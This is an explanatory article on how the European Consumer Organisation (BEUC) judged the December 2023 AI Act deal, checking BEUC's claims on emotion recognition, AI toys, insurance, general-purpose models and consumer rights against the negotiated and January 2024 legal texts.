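# BEUC's reaction to the December 2023 political agreement on the EU AI Act

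## What was agreed in December 2023, and what had BEUC asked for?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then had to agree on it, and their negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The next day, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) called the result "underwhelming" in a press release, *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). BEUC had been pressing for changes since the day the proposal came out, but the negotiators had decided against BEUC on one of its main points more than six weeks before the December deal.

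BEUC stands for Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. Consumer groups from six countries founded it in 1962, and according to BEUC's *Who we are* it now represents 42 independent consumer organisations from 31 countries and has more than 50 staff in Brussels. It refuses corporate funding. BEUC's *Financial Information* puts its 2024 income at €6.8 million. About two fifths of that came from the EU, with 35.2% from an operating grant and 4.5% from EU-funded projects. Another 29.9% came from foundation-funded projects, 27.6% from members' fees and the rest from other sources. BEUC's releases carry the line "Co-funded by the European Union". Despite the EU funding, BEUC has attacked Commission proposals, including the one for the AI Act.

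### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes these tiers as they stood after the deal.

The top tier is banned practices, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits, and toys whose voice assistants encourage children to do dangerous things. The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk either because its use is listed in the law's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment and access to education, or because it is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a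 medical device or a drone. According to the European Commission, such products always count as high-risk when those other laws require an outside body to check them.

A third tier carries only transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. All other AI systems, which the Commission expected to be the vast majority, face no obligations under the Act. The Commission's examples were spam filters and recommender systems, the software that picks what a person sees next on a platform.

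General-purpose AI models are hard to classify by use, because the same model can draft a recipe or screen job applicants. The negotiators therefore added separate rules for these models on top of the tiers.

### How negotiators could have a deal without a text

Parliament and the Council must adopt an identical text before an EU law can pass. They usually negotiate this text in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. Trilogues are routine, although the EU treaties do not mention them. In *Understanding trilogue*, Del Monte (2025) counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term.

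The Council adopted its negotiating mandate for the AI Act in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue took place that same day. The working document for trilogues has four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Officials and parliamentary aides go through it in technical meetings, and politicians negotiate the issues their staff cannot resolve. Del Monte notes that the line between technical and political matters is often blurred.

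The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 24 November from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, marks in green the rows that needed only confirmation and in red those that needed a political decision. Twelve topics remained for the fifth trilogue on 6 December, including the list of bans, the rules for general-purpose AI, the fines and the date of entry into force.

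Politicians can settle a disputed point with a bargain such as "ban this, but only at work and in schools", but someone still has to write the definitions, exceptions and cross-references. This is why the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), its 9 December announcement of the deal, said further technical work would follow "in the coming weeks". After that, the ambassadors would have to endorse the text, lawyer-linguists would revise it, and both institutions would formally adopt it. The Council added the compromise text to its announcement only on 2 February 2024, so anyone who judged the deal on 9 December did so without a complete law to read.

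### BEUC's demands before the final talks

BEUC first responded to the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021, the day it was published, in *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021). It complained that nearly all the rules applied only to high-risk systems, which left out everyday products such as smart thermostats. It also objected that the ban on manipulative AI covered physical and psychological harm but not financial loss, that consumers got no rights of their own and no way to seek redress, and that companies would largely assess their own compliance. Monique Goyens, BEUC's director general, said, for example, that a person whose insurance premium depends on an algorithm should at least be able to learn how it reached the figure and to contest it.

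In October, BEUC published a longer position paper, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021). It asked for outside assessment of all high-risk systems and a ban, except for health and research, on emotion recognition, meaning AI that infers people's feelings from data such as their face or voice. BEUC also objected that the proposal would stop member states from adding national restrictions on anything within its very broad definition of AI, while imposing substantial duties only on the narrow high-risk group. A voice assistant could therefore escape stricter national law while facing few duties under the Act.

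Parliament moved considerably closer to BEUC's position. After the lead committees voted in May 2023, Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, said that consumers could "breathe a sigh of relief". The committees had backed individual rights, collective redress and specific rules for generative AI, which produces text or images. But BEUC's *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023) also listed serious objections. The committees had given developers too much discretion over whether their systems counted as high-risk, and had not banned companies from using emotion recognition on consumers.

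BEUC's *AI and Generative AI* (2023), published on 25 July, set out its position for the trilogues, which it called the final legislative stage. As Mangin reported in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, BEUC wanted Parliament's version on most subjects, including users' rights, generative AI and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. But on the classification of high-risk systems, it wanted to return to the Commission's original text, without Parliament's or the Council's amendments. For generative AI, BEUC's paper called for companies to publish their risk assessments, with a short plain version for consumers. Under its proposals, companies that found a risk could sell the system only if they could mitigate it.

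### The letter of 2 October 2023

BEUC condensed all this into a two-page letter to policy-makers, *AI Act* (2023), which made four requests. The letter is dated the first day of the third trilogue, where the presidency hoped to settle how the Act would classify high-risk systems and which uses belonged on the list. Those talks failed, leaving both questions open.

**BEUC opposed a filter on high-risk status.** Under the Commission's proposal, every system on the Annex III list was automatically high-risk. The filter would let some listed systems out, and BEUC objected that developers would make that judgement about their own products. Careless developers could use it to avoid the rules while careful ones bore the costs of compliance, and authorities would struggle with enforcement. In September, BEUC had joined the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now and 115 other organisations in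 a joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), which blamed corporate lobbying for the idea. A list of broad areas will include some trivial tools, which is a reasonable argument for narrowing the list or having an authority grant exemptions, but it does not show that developers should decide.

BEUC regretted that no institution had proposed to ban the use of emotion recognition on consumers. It worried that companies could use the technology to invade people's privacy and manipulate them. BEUC wrote that emotion recognition should "at the very least" join the high-risk list, as Parliament wanted. In 2021 it had asked for a near-total ban, and it presumably lowered its demand because a ban on consumer uses no longer looked achievable.

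BEUC wanted the rules to cover all generative AI. It argued that if they applied only in high-risk settings, the Act would hardly apply to ChatGPT or Replika, a companion chatbot. It also opposed limiting the rules to the biggest companies, because consumers suffer the same harm whoever built the system. In its letter, BEUC pointed out that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently, and that a firm that is small now may become large.

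**New rights for consumers.** Parliament's text already contained the five that BEUC wanted to keep:

- a right to complain to a national supervisory authority;
- a right to collective redress, so that consumers could seek compensation together and consumer groups could ask courts to stop infringements;
- a right to know that a high-risk system is in use;
- a right to an explanation when such a system plays a part in a decision with legal effects;
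- a right to take a supervisory authority to court, for example when it neglects its duties.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets consumer organisations seek collective redress by suing on behalf of many people, but only for breaches of the laws listed in its annex. Parliament had proposed adding the AI Act to that annex. BEUC saw no reason to leave it out when the EU had brought the Digital Services Act and other recent digital laws within the directive's scope.

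### From October to the deal

Three weeks later, on 23 October, BEUC sounded more alarmed. In *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), it responded to leaked proposals for the next day's trilogue. BEUC said the method for deciding which duties applied to which generative systems was unclear and complex, and it feared that only systems from very large companies would face proper rules. Mangin reported in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* that some fifteen start-up associations wrote to the negotiators that same day with the opposite concern, that the duties would be too heavy for small firms.

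The trilogue of 24 October left general-purpose AI unresolved but, according to the Council of the EU, produced an agreement on how to classify high-risk systems. The terms announced in December kept that classification filter.

In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the negotiators' term at the time for the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. As Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing what a model can do and its limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The governments reasoned that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. BEUC had been complaining that the binding rules would cover too few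 models, and now three of the EU's largest member states wanted the Act to contain no binding rules for these models. Parliament insisted on including them, and according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a compromise based on graduated duties was becoming less likely.

The outline of a deal on emotion recognition was visible by 24 November. The presidency proposed to ban the technology at work and in education and to treat other uses as high-risk, which matched BEUC's fallback request.

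### The terms announced on 8 and 9 December

After the three-day final trilogue, the European Parliament listed the new bans in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They covered social scoring, AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, emotion recognition at work and in schools, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and systems that categorise people by sensitive traits such as religion or sexual orientation. Police could still use remote biometric identification in public places for a limited set of purposes.

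Before using a high-risk system, deployers would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, a duty that Parliament said would also apply to banks and insurers. Developers of all general-purpose models would have transparency duties, which meant providing technical documentation, complying with copyright law and summarising the training content. For models posing "systemic risk", they would also have to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures. These rules were much closer to Parliament's position than to the three governments' paper. Codes of practice remained, but as a temporary way for developers of systemic-risk models to comply with binding duties.

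Fines for banned practices would reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Most of the Act would apply two years after it entered into force, but the bans would apply after six months and the rules for general-purpose AI after twelve.

Set against the October letter, the announcements gave BEUC a mixed result:

| BEUC's request | What the institutions announced |
|---|---|
| Automatic high-risk status | Not granted. The Council of the EU described a classification that spares systems unlikely to pose significant risks. |
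| Emotion recognition banned, or at least high-risk | The fallback. The ban covers work and education, and the European Commission put emotion recognition among high-risk systems. |
| Rules for all generative AI | Partly granted. Every general-purpose model has basic duties, but the heavier ones depend on the model's impact. |
| Right to complain | Granted. |
| Right to an explanation | Granted, according to the European Parliament. |
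| Right to know a high-risk system is in use | Unclear. The institutions mentioned notices for chatbots and emotion recognition, but no general right. |
| Collective redress | No mention. |
| Right to take an authority to court | No mention. |

The last two rows are less certain. The 9 December press announcement did not mention those rights, but press announcements leave things out and the legal text was unfinished, so the omission does not prove that Parliament had given them up.

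## What did BEUC praise and criticise on 9 December 2023?

In its one-page release, BEUC welcomed the deal's ban on social scoring, the right to complain to an authority, collective redress, and high-risk status for insurance that uses AI. It complained that emotion recognition would stay legal for use on consumers, that AI toys and virtual assistants would face almost no rules, and that the rules for the models behind ChatGPT were too weak. Most of this fits what the EU institutions announced that weekend. But BEUC did not mention that the deal partly banned emotion recognition and gave it the high-risk status BEUC had requested as a fallback two months earlier.

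### What BEUC welcomed

BEUC's Ursula Pachl called social scoring "hugely unfair and arbitrary", and all three institutions had announced a ban on it. The European Commission specified that the ban covered scoring by companies, which concerns people as consumers, as well as by governments.

According to the Council of the EU, any "natural or legal person" could complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, and expect it to follow a set procedure. A legal person can be an organisation, so consumer groups could apparently complain in their own name.

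Pachl also said that consumers would be able to go to court as a group if an AI system caused mass harm. The institutions' announcements had not mentioned this, but Steffi Lemke, the German minister responsible for consumer protection, said that consumer associations would be able to take legal action over infringements (Reuters, 2023). Lemke's government had a seat in the Council, so her statement is decent evidence that the negotiators had agreed to this. Neither Lemke nor Pachl said which law would make it possible.

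The claim about insurance is harder to check. The European Parliament had said that the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights would cover insurers. This implies that some insurance systems were high-risk but doesn't show which ones, so Pachl's phrase "insurance using AI" may have been too broad.

BEUC did not mention the right to an explanation, which it had requested in October and which Parliament had just announced. BEUC introduced its list of new rights with "such as", so it did not present the list as complete. Still, the right to an explanation was one of BEUC's clearest gains and was directly relevant to its 2021 complaint about unexplained insurance premiums.

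### Emotion recognition

BEUC wrote that systems which identify and analyse consumers' feelings "will still be allowed", and called this very worrying because such systems are invasive and inaccurate. The deal did still allow their use on consumers, but BEUC did not mention that it banned them at work and in education, as both Parliament and the Council had announced. One could defend the omission by arguing that employees and pupils are not acting as consumers, but someone who read only the release would have concluded that the negotiators had not restricted emotion recognition.

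The main press report on BEUC's reaction was Meyer (2023), *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, a Fortune newsletter of 11 December. Meyer wrote that BEUC was worried about emotion recognition "outside the workplace", a qualification BEUC had not included. Meyer did not mention the ban in education, which BEUC had also left out.

BEUC also didn't say what would happen to the uses that stayed legal. The Commission's announcement lists emotion recognition among the high-risk systems. The official copy is marked as updated on 10 December, but ArtDependence's *European Commission reaches Deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an art magazine's repost dated 9 December, has the same sentence. The information was therefore very likely public on the day of BEUC's release, although BEUC may have published a few hours too early to see it.

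The Commission and the Council had also both announced that anyone using such a system must inform the people exposed to it. A shop that wanted to read its customers' faces would have to tell them, and its system would have to meet the high-risk requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. These rules partly address BEUC's objection that the technology is inaccurate. They do much less about its invasiveness, since a system that reads feelings more accurately is, if anything, more invasive. BEUC had good reason to remain dissatisfied, but "still allowed" was a poor description of these terms.

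The same day, the digital rights network EDRi gave a more exact account in *EU AI Act* (2023), which describes a full ban that applies only in workplaces and education. EDRi's objection, which differed from BEUC's, was that the ban did not cover policing, borders or migration, the settings it considered most harmful.

### Toys and virtual assistants

BEUC complained that the Act focused on high-risk systems and left products such as AI toys and virtual assistants "basically unregulated". It had made the same objection about smart thermostats in 2021. The EU institutions' descriptions of the rules largely support this objection. The Commission wrote that minimal-risk systems would get a "free-pass", and the Council called the duties for limited-risk systems "very light".

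A virtual assistant would presumably have to make clear that it is a machine, as a chatbot must. That disclosure would not assure its owner that its advice is good or that it doesn't steer people towards particular products.

BEUC's claim is less accurate for toys. Pachl said without qualification that AI-powered toys "are not considered high-risk systems". But the bans covered talking toys that encourage dangerous behaviour, and some toys might also become high-risk as regulated products if toy-safety law required an outside body to check them.

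The technology lobby group CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, read the deal in the opposite way. In *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), it complained that "certain low-risk AI systems" would face strict requirements without justification, but it didn't name any. For everyday consumer products, the Council's description of the requirements as "very light" is much closer to BEUC's reading. CCIA Europe may have been thinking of general-purpose models, which are subject to rules regardless of how people use them. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, made that objection explicitly.

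### The models behind ChatGPT

BEUC criticised the general-purpose AI rules and did not welcome any part of them, even though Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. BEUC objected that developers would not have to submit their models to an independent third-party audit or disclose enough for the public to scrutinise the models.

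The announcements support the point about audits. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also read the deal this way, according to *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the European AI Fund's round-up of reactions. Shrishak expected most general-purpose models to face mainly transparency duties, apparently with no risk assessment, cybersecurity requirements or third-party assessment. Stricter duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In Shrishak's view, only OpenAI's GPT-4 was then known to exceed that threshold, although Google had not published a figure for Gemini. The Commission could also designate other models, for example because many businesses used them.

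The paid version of ChatGPT, BEUC's own example, ran on GPT-4, a model that would face the heaviest duties in the deal. Developers of such models would have to run evaluations and adversarial tests, which try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour, but would not have to have each model independently audited. The closest thing to an outside check was a scientific panel of independent experts, which, according to the Commission, would issue alerts about systemic risks and help to classify and test models.

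BEUC's criticism about transparency depends on who gets the information. The Commission promised "transparency along the value chain", meaning between the developer of a model and the companies that build products on it. Breton (2023) likewise stressed in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* that developers would share important information with these companies, many of them small. This helps a firm that builds a chatbot, but the chatbot's users may never see the information. The public could examine the summaries of training content, but none of the institutions had announced the published risk assessments that BEUC had proposed in July.

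### Pachl's argument about goodwill

Pachl said that too many issues had been left "under-regulated, with an over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate". Her examples were virtual assistants, AI toys, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Her reasoning seems to be that where the law imposes few duties, each company decides how far to protect consumers from manipulation and discrimination.

When BEUC called these issues "under-regulated", it was complaining that the negotiators had settled them with rules that were too weak, not that they had left them open. It had used nearly the same word about generative AI in October. BusinessEurope (2023), which represents employers, did complain that the deal was rushed and left "many open questions".

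The argument about goodwill is strongest for products outside the high-risk tier. The Commission said that companies could commit to codes of conduct for minimal-risk systems "on a voluntary basis", so a company that ignored such a code would not break any rule in the Act.

Pachl's word "goodwill" fits the rules for general-purpose models less well, because they were legal duties backed by fines. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, called the framework for these models "binding but balanced". The Commission also announced fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for breaches of obligations other than the bans. Bitkom's complaint was almost the reverse of Pachl's. It favoured mandatory self-regulation through codes of practice, and regretted that the codes would cover only a small part of the requirements while the law fixed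 the rest. Pachl still had grounds to worry about how demanding the codes would be, since industry would help to write them, together with scientists, civil society and the Commission.

Pachl could have made a stronger case by citing the filter on high-risk status, which BEUC had opposed in its October letter but did not mention in December. EDRi criticised the "wide discretion" the filter gave developers, while CCIA Europe welcomed it as an improvement. According to the European AI Fund, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe suggested that a company claiming the exemption should submit a fundamental rights impact assessment as proof. BEUC may have meant its general remark about self-regulation to cover the filter, but it did not say so.

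### Those who thought the deal protected consumers, or went too far

Lemke gave the most direct reply to BEUC's overall verdict, although it was not addressed to BEUC. The minister said the deal protected consumers from the risks of AI and would require companies to provide information on how their systems worked and explain AI-based decisions. Parliament had announced a narrower right to explanations, which covered only decisions based on high-risk systems and so would usually exclude a virtual assistant's recommendation. Lemke was also defending a deal the minister's own government had helped to negotiate. Lemke and Pachl agreed that consumers would gain access to group legal action, but disagreed about the value of the rest of the deal.

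Industry groups mostly thought the rules were too strict. CCIA Europe said that AI companies and talent might leave Europe. Bitkom called the agreement a political "shop-window" success at the expense of business and society. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it quoted Iris Plöger of the Federation of German Industries (BDI), who said that the Act endangered competitiveness and rested on immature criteria. These were forecasts about the economy, and the groups' short statements offered little evidence for them. They also do not contradict BEUC's specific claims, because a rule can be expensive for developers without requiring an independent audit.

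Smaller AI firms were less hostile. The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 start-ups and other small companies, welcomed the deal with reservations in *EU AI Act* (2023). It objected to using computing power to identify risky models, because developers were moving towards smaller models that need less hardware. It also noted that the deal was in some respects less strict than Parliament's original position.

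BEUC and CCIA Europe disagreed partly because they compared the agreement with different texts. BEUC had wanted Parliament's version on most subjects, while CCIA Europe measured the result against the Commission's 2021 proposal, which it considered sensible. The compromise fell short of Parliament's version but went well beyond the Commission's, so it was likely to disappoint both.

Meyer's newsletter placed BEUC among the dissatisfied, along with CCIA Europe, EDRi and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies. It quoted BEUC on virtual assistants and consumers' fears of manipulation, but left out the four things BEUC had welcomed and its criticism of general-purpose AI. Reuters did not include BEUC in its round-up.

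### What BEUC asked for next

BEUC's requests were about what should happen after the negotiations. Pachl wanted authorities to enforce the Act properly, and wanted product safety law, consumer law and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to serve as "an additional safety net". The second request followed from BEUC's criticism, because if the Act left many consumer products almost untouched, other laws would have to cover them. In its press release, BEUC asked nothing of the officials who still had to write the text, and it described the Act's contents without saying that the wording was unfinished. It could have raised drafting points in private.

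Other groups paid much more attention to the drafting. CCIA Europe said the Act would be a missed opportunity without "strong improvements at technical level" in the coming weeks. EDRi said the details would matter, and that it could not fully assess the deal until it saw the technical drafts. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI Association, said the technical negotiators and the Commission now had to find robust criteria for foundation models and high-risk uses.

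Fritz-Ulli Pieper, a technology lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Reuters that nobody knew what the final wording would be. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, published on 13 December 2023, that officials would settle "crucial details" in technical meetings throughout December and January.

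## What did the technical talks do with the points BEUC had raised?

The technical talks left the political agreement unchanged on nearly all of BEUC's points. The legal text of 26 January 2024 banned emotion recognition only at work and in education, set light requirements for ordinary virtual assistants and required no independent audits of general-purpose models. It contained four of the five consumer rights BEUC had requested in October, more than the December announcements had shown. But negotiators had settled most of this before BEUC published its release, and the governments known to have pressed for changes afterwards mainly wanted lighter rules for models.

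### From 12 December to 2 February

Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters that officials and parliamentary aides had scheduled 11 technical meetings, starting on Tuesday 12 December. Their sources expected the meetings to cover many topics, including the scope of the law, the legal basis for biometric surveillance by governments, copyright, and how to regulate systems such as ChatGPT. If so, the rules for general-purpose models, one of BEUC's main complaints, were still partly open.

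The presidency of the Council of the EU, which Belgium took over from Spain in January, described the work more narrowly. It told the ambassadors in note 5662/24 of 26 January that the final trilogue had produced agreement "on all political issues" and that the technical work in January had then aligned the recitals with the articles. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties of their own.

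Both accounts can be largely right. Reuters' sources were describing plans, while the presidency was looking back and mentioned only the January work. The presidency also had a reason to present the political questions as settled, since it wanted the ambassadors to approve the text. The document looks more like the result of hurried drafting than of renegotiation. It has two articles numbered 68a, and a passage on codes of practice still refers to "Article E", a placeholder from a November draft.

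The drafters had to finish by 22 January. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, governments received the text on the afternoon of Sunday 21 January. The next day, Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi published an 892-page version that showed the institutions' original positions beside the draft agreement. Laura Caroli, an adviser in the Parliament, then posted a 258-page consolidated text. National officials were due to discuss the agreement that Wednesday, and Bertuzzi expected them to have time only for the key articles. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, endorsed the text unanimously on 2 February.

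### Emotion recognition

The partial ban on emotion recognition announced in December is in Article 5(1)(dc), with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. Annex III, point 1(ab), classifies other emotion recognition systems as high-risk.

Recital 26c supports part of BEUC's argument. It mentions "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and describes such systems as unreliable and intrusive. These objections apply equally in shops and offices. The recital justifies the narrower ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education. There is some logic to this, since a customer can leave a shop more easily than an employee can leave a job. But customers can only avoid a system if they know it is analysing their emotions.

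### An example: a voice assistant that infers its owner's mood

Suppose a company sells a home voice assistant that infers from its owner's tone whether they are sad or angry, and adapts its suggestions.

The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, so it would not normally apply in a private home. Article 5(1)(a) separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Steering a sad person towards a box of chocolates would be unlikely to qualify, but steering them into a ruinous loan might. The 2021 proposal covered only physical or psychological harm. The final article doesn't have that limit, so it seems to meet BEUC's earlier objection about financial loss.

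Article 3(34) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. According to recital 8a, detecting a raised voice or tiredness does not count, but inferring anger from a raised voice does. An assistant that guessed its owner's mood from words alone would probably fall outside the definition, but this one uses tone, so it is on the high-risk list. Its maker would have to manage its risks, meet the data requirements and register it in an EU database.

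Under the transparency rules in Article 52(1), makers must let people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a smart speaker. Article 52(2) is more useful here because the deployer of an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. But under Article 3(4), someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the speaker's owner has no duty to warn guests. The company might count as the deployer if it runs the assistant as an online service, but the text does not settle this. If the company is not the deployer, nobody has to give the notice.

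BEUC's description of virtual assistants as "basically unregulated" is inaccurate for this product but nearly accurate for an assistant without the mood function. Such an assistant would not normally be high-risk, and its maker's main duty beyond disclosure would be to mark synthetic speech in a machine-readable way under Article 52(1a).

### Toys and insurance

The text confirms that some AI toys can be high-risk, because Annex II lists the EU's toy safety directive. A toy qualifies under Article 6(1) only if toy law requires an outside body, rather than the maker, to assess it, and the AI is the toy itself or a component that affects its safety.

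Makers of high-risk toys also get more time to comply, because under Article 85 the rules for regulated products apply 36 months after the Act enters into force, a year later than most of the Act. IAPP noted that this longer deadline had attracted little public attention in December.

BEUC's release overstated how much of the insurance sector the deal covers. Annex III, point 5(ca), covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not car, home or travel insurance. It does apply to small insurers, which the Council had originally wanted to exempt. The Council of the EU's note of 25 September explains that its presidency proposed dropping the exemption because the effect on people's rights does not depend on the size of the company. BEUC made much the same argument about generative AI a week later.

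Article 29a requires insurers to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. The presidency assured the ambassadors that this was a "light version" of the duty and "relatively easy to comply with".

### The filter on high-risk status

Article 6(2a) contains the filter that BEUC had opposed. A system on the Annex III list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, which is the case when it meets at least one of four criteria:

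- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Recital 32a gives examples such as software that sorts incoming documents or polishes the language of a draft.

As BEUC had feared, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) makes this judgement. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system and show the documentation to authorities on request. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. But the provider doesn't need advance approval, so a wrong exemption could last until someone checks it.

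The filter is less dangerous for consumers because of an exception for systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate someone using personal data. These systems always remain high-risk. Credit scoring and the pricing of an individual's health insurance would normally count as profiling, and the mood-reading assistant probably would too.

On this point, BEUC had reason to prefer the Commission's original text to Parliament's. According to the September note, Parliament wanted to loosen the criteria to give providers more freedom in classifying their own systems.

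The text also fell short of BEUC's 2021 demand for outside assessment of all high-risk systems. Providers check their own compliance for everything on the Annex III list except biometric systems, although Article 43(6) lets the Commission change this later.

### General-purpose models

Article 52c contains the basic duties announced in December for all general-purpose models, and Article 52d adds the heavier ones for models with systemic risk. Article 52a keeps the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 computing operations. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to keep technical documentation or inform companies that build on their models.

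BEUC wanted protection regardless of a company's size. The final rule helped by covering more models than the Council of the EU's draft of 28 November, which had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. But the draft would also have required providers of all general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the January text weakened that protection by requiring it only for systemic-risk models.

As BEUC had complained, no article in the text requires an independent third party to audit a model. But Article 68j allows the AI Office, the Commission's new body for these models, to evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so, and to demand access to the source code. The AI Office can choose to do this when a provider's information is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may then restrict the model or order its withdrawal.

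BEUC was also largely right about public scrutiny. The public gets little more than a list of systemic-risk models and the training summary, which under recital 60k should not be technically detailed.

The codes of practice depend less on companies' goodwill than BEUC's release implied, because providers of models with systemic risk that do not follow an approved code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. However, the Commission cannot fine model providers until a year after the rules start to apply.

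### The five consumer rights

BEUC had cited an article number for each right in its October letter, which makes the comparison straightforward.

The right to complain in Article 68a has a gap for users of ChatGPT. The article lets people complain to national market surveillance authorities, but under Article 68f only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Only recital 84aa mentions complaints to the AI Office.

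Article 68d allows collective redress by adding the AI Act to the annex of the Representative Actions Directive, as BEUC had asked. Pachl and Lemke had said consumers would be able to take group action, but had not given this legal basis for it.

Article 29(6b) contains the right to know that a high-risk system is in use, which the December announcements had left unclear. Deployers must inform people when a system on the Annex III list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

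Article 68c grants the right to an explanation of a decision, but with more conditions than BEUC had wanted. The decision must rely on a system on the Annex III list and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety and fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This comes close to what Goyens had asked for in 2021 when the decision is about a life insurance premium, but the article gives no such right for car insurance premiums.

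BEUC did not get the right to take a supervisory authority to court. Parliament had put it in Article 68b, but the January text has no Article 68b. Recital 84aa says that EU and national law already provide effective remedies, so a consumer who wants to sue an inactive authority would have to rely on those.

### Did BEUC move the text?

Earlier Council of the EU notes, including the one of 24 November, show how far negotiators had come on most of these points before BEUC's 9 December release.

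| Outcome in the January text | Where it stood before the release |
|---|---|
| Life and health insurance high-risk | In the presidency's compromise list by 25 September |
| Complaints, explanations and collective redress | Articles ready for confirmation by 25 September, and provisionally agreed by 24 November |
| No right to sue an authority | Article 68b left out of the September package |
| Filter on high-risk status | Agreed on 24 October |
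| Partial ban on emotion recognition, other uses high-risk | Proposed by 24 November, agreed in the final trilogue |
| Threshold of 10^25 | Agreed in the final trilogue |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | No clear date |

Articles described as "ready" in the September package were not necessarily final, because Parliament still had to check some passages. BEUC's release still came too late to have caused most of these results. The articles on complaints, explanations and collective redress were also ready a week before BEUC's October letter. The letter may have encouraged Parliament to defend them, but the Council's notes do not show this. Among these rights, only the duty to give notice has an unclear history, and that does not show that BEUC secured it in January.

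Similar wording is also weak evidence of BEUC's influence. BEUC had wanted other laws to provide "an additional safety net", and recital 82 describes the EU's general product safety regulation as "a safety net" for products that are not high-risk. But the Commission had already used that phrase in its 2021 proposal to describe an older product safety law.

The Council's notes and the press reports mention no letter from BEUC to the negotiators, and no meeting with them, between 9 December and 2 February. That is weak evidence of inactivity, because such sources seldom record lobbying by consumer groups. The meeting registers of MEPs and commissioners, or documents released on request, would be better places to look. It is unclear whether BEUC tried to influence the drafting, and there is no evidence that it changed the wording.

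The pressure from France and Germany is much better documented. Mangin wrote in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* that, in late January, France led a group of countries still trying to influence the text. France and Germany reportedly wanted to return to the subject of general-purpose AI. IAPP relayed Bertuzzi's report that France was considering whether it could gather enough governments to stop the Council from approving the text (a blocking minority), in order to win concessions on foundation models.

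Germany gave way first, after the liberal FDP dropped its objections. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced on 30 January that the country would support the agreement. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France followed.

Accounts differ on how much France obtained. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that France "backed down" on its two remaining objections, which were that the systemic-risk threshold was too low and the copyright transparency rule too broad. Agence Europe reports that France secured regular updates of the threshold and a recital protecting business secrets, and quotes the French finance ministry as saying "we have been heard". The ministry had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but the text is consistent with its account. The November draft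 allowed the Commission to update the threshold, but Article 52a(3) requires it to do so when necessary. Recital 60k protects trade secrets. France did not get a higher threshold or voluntary rules.

The duty to update the threshold could still work against BEUC's aims. If the threshold rises along with the most advanced models, the heavier duties could stop applying to older or smaller models that millions of consumers still use. The Commission could designate such models individually, but it would have to decide to do so.

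## How have BEUC's criticisms fared since the Act was adopted?

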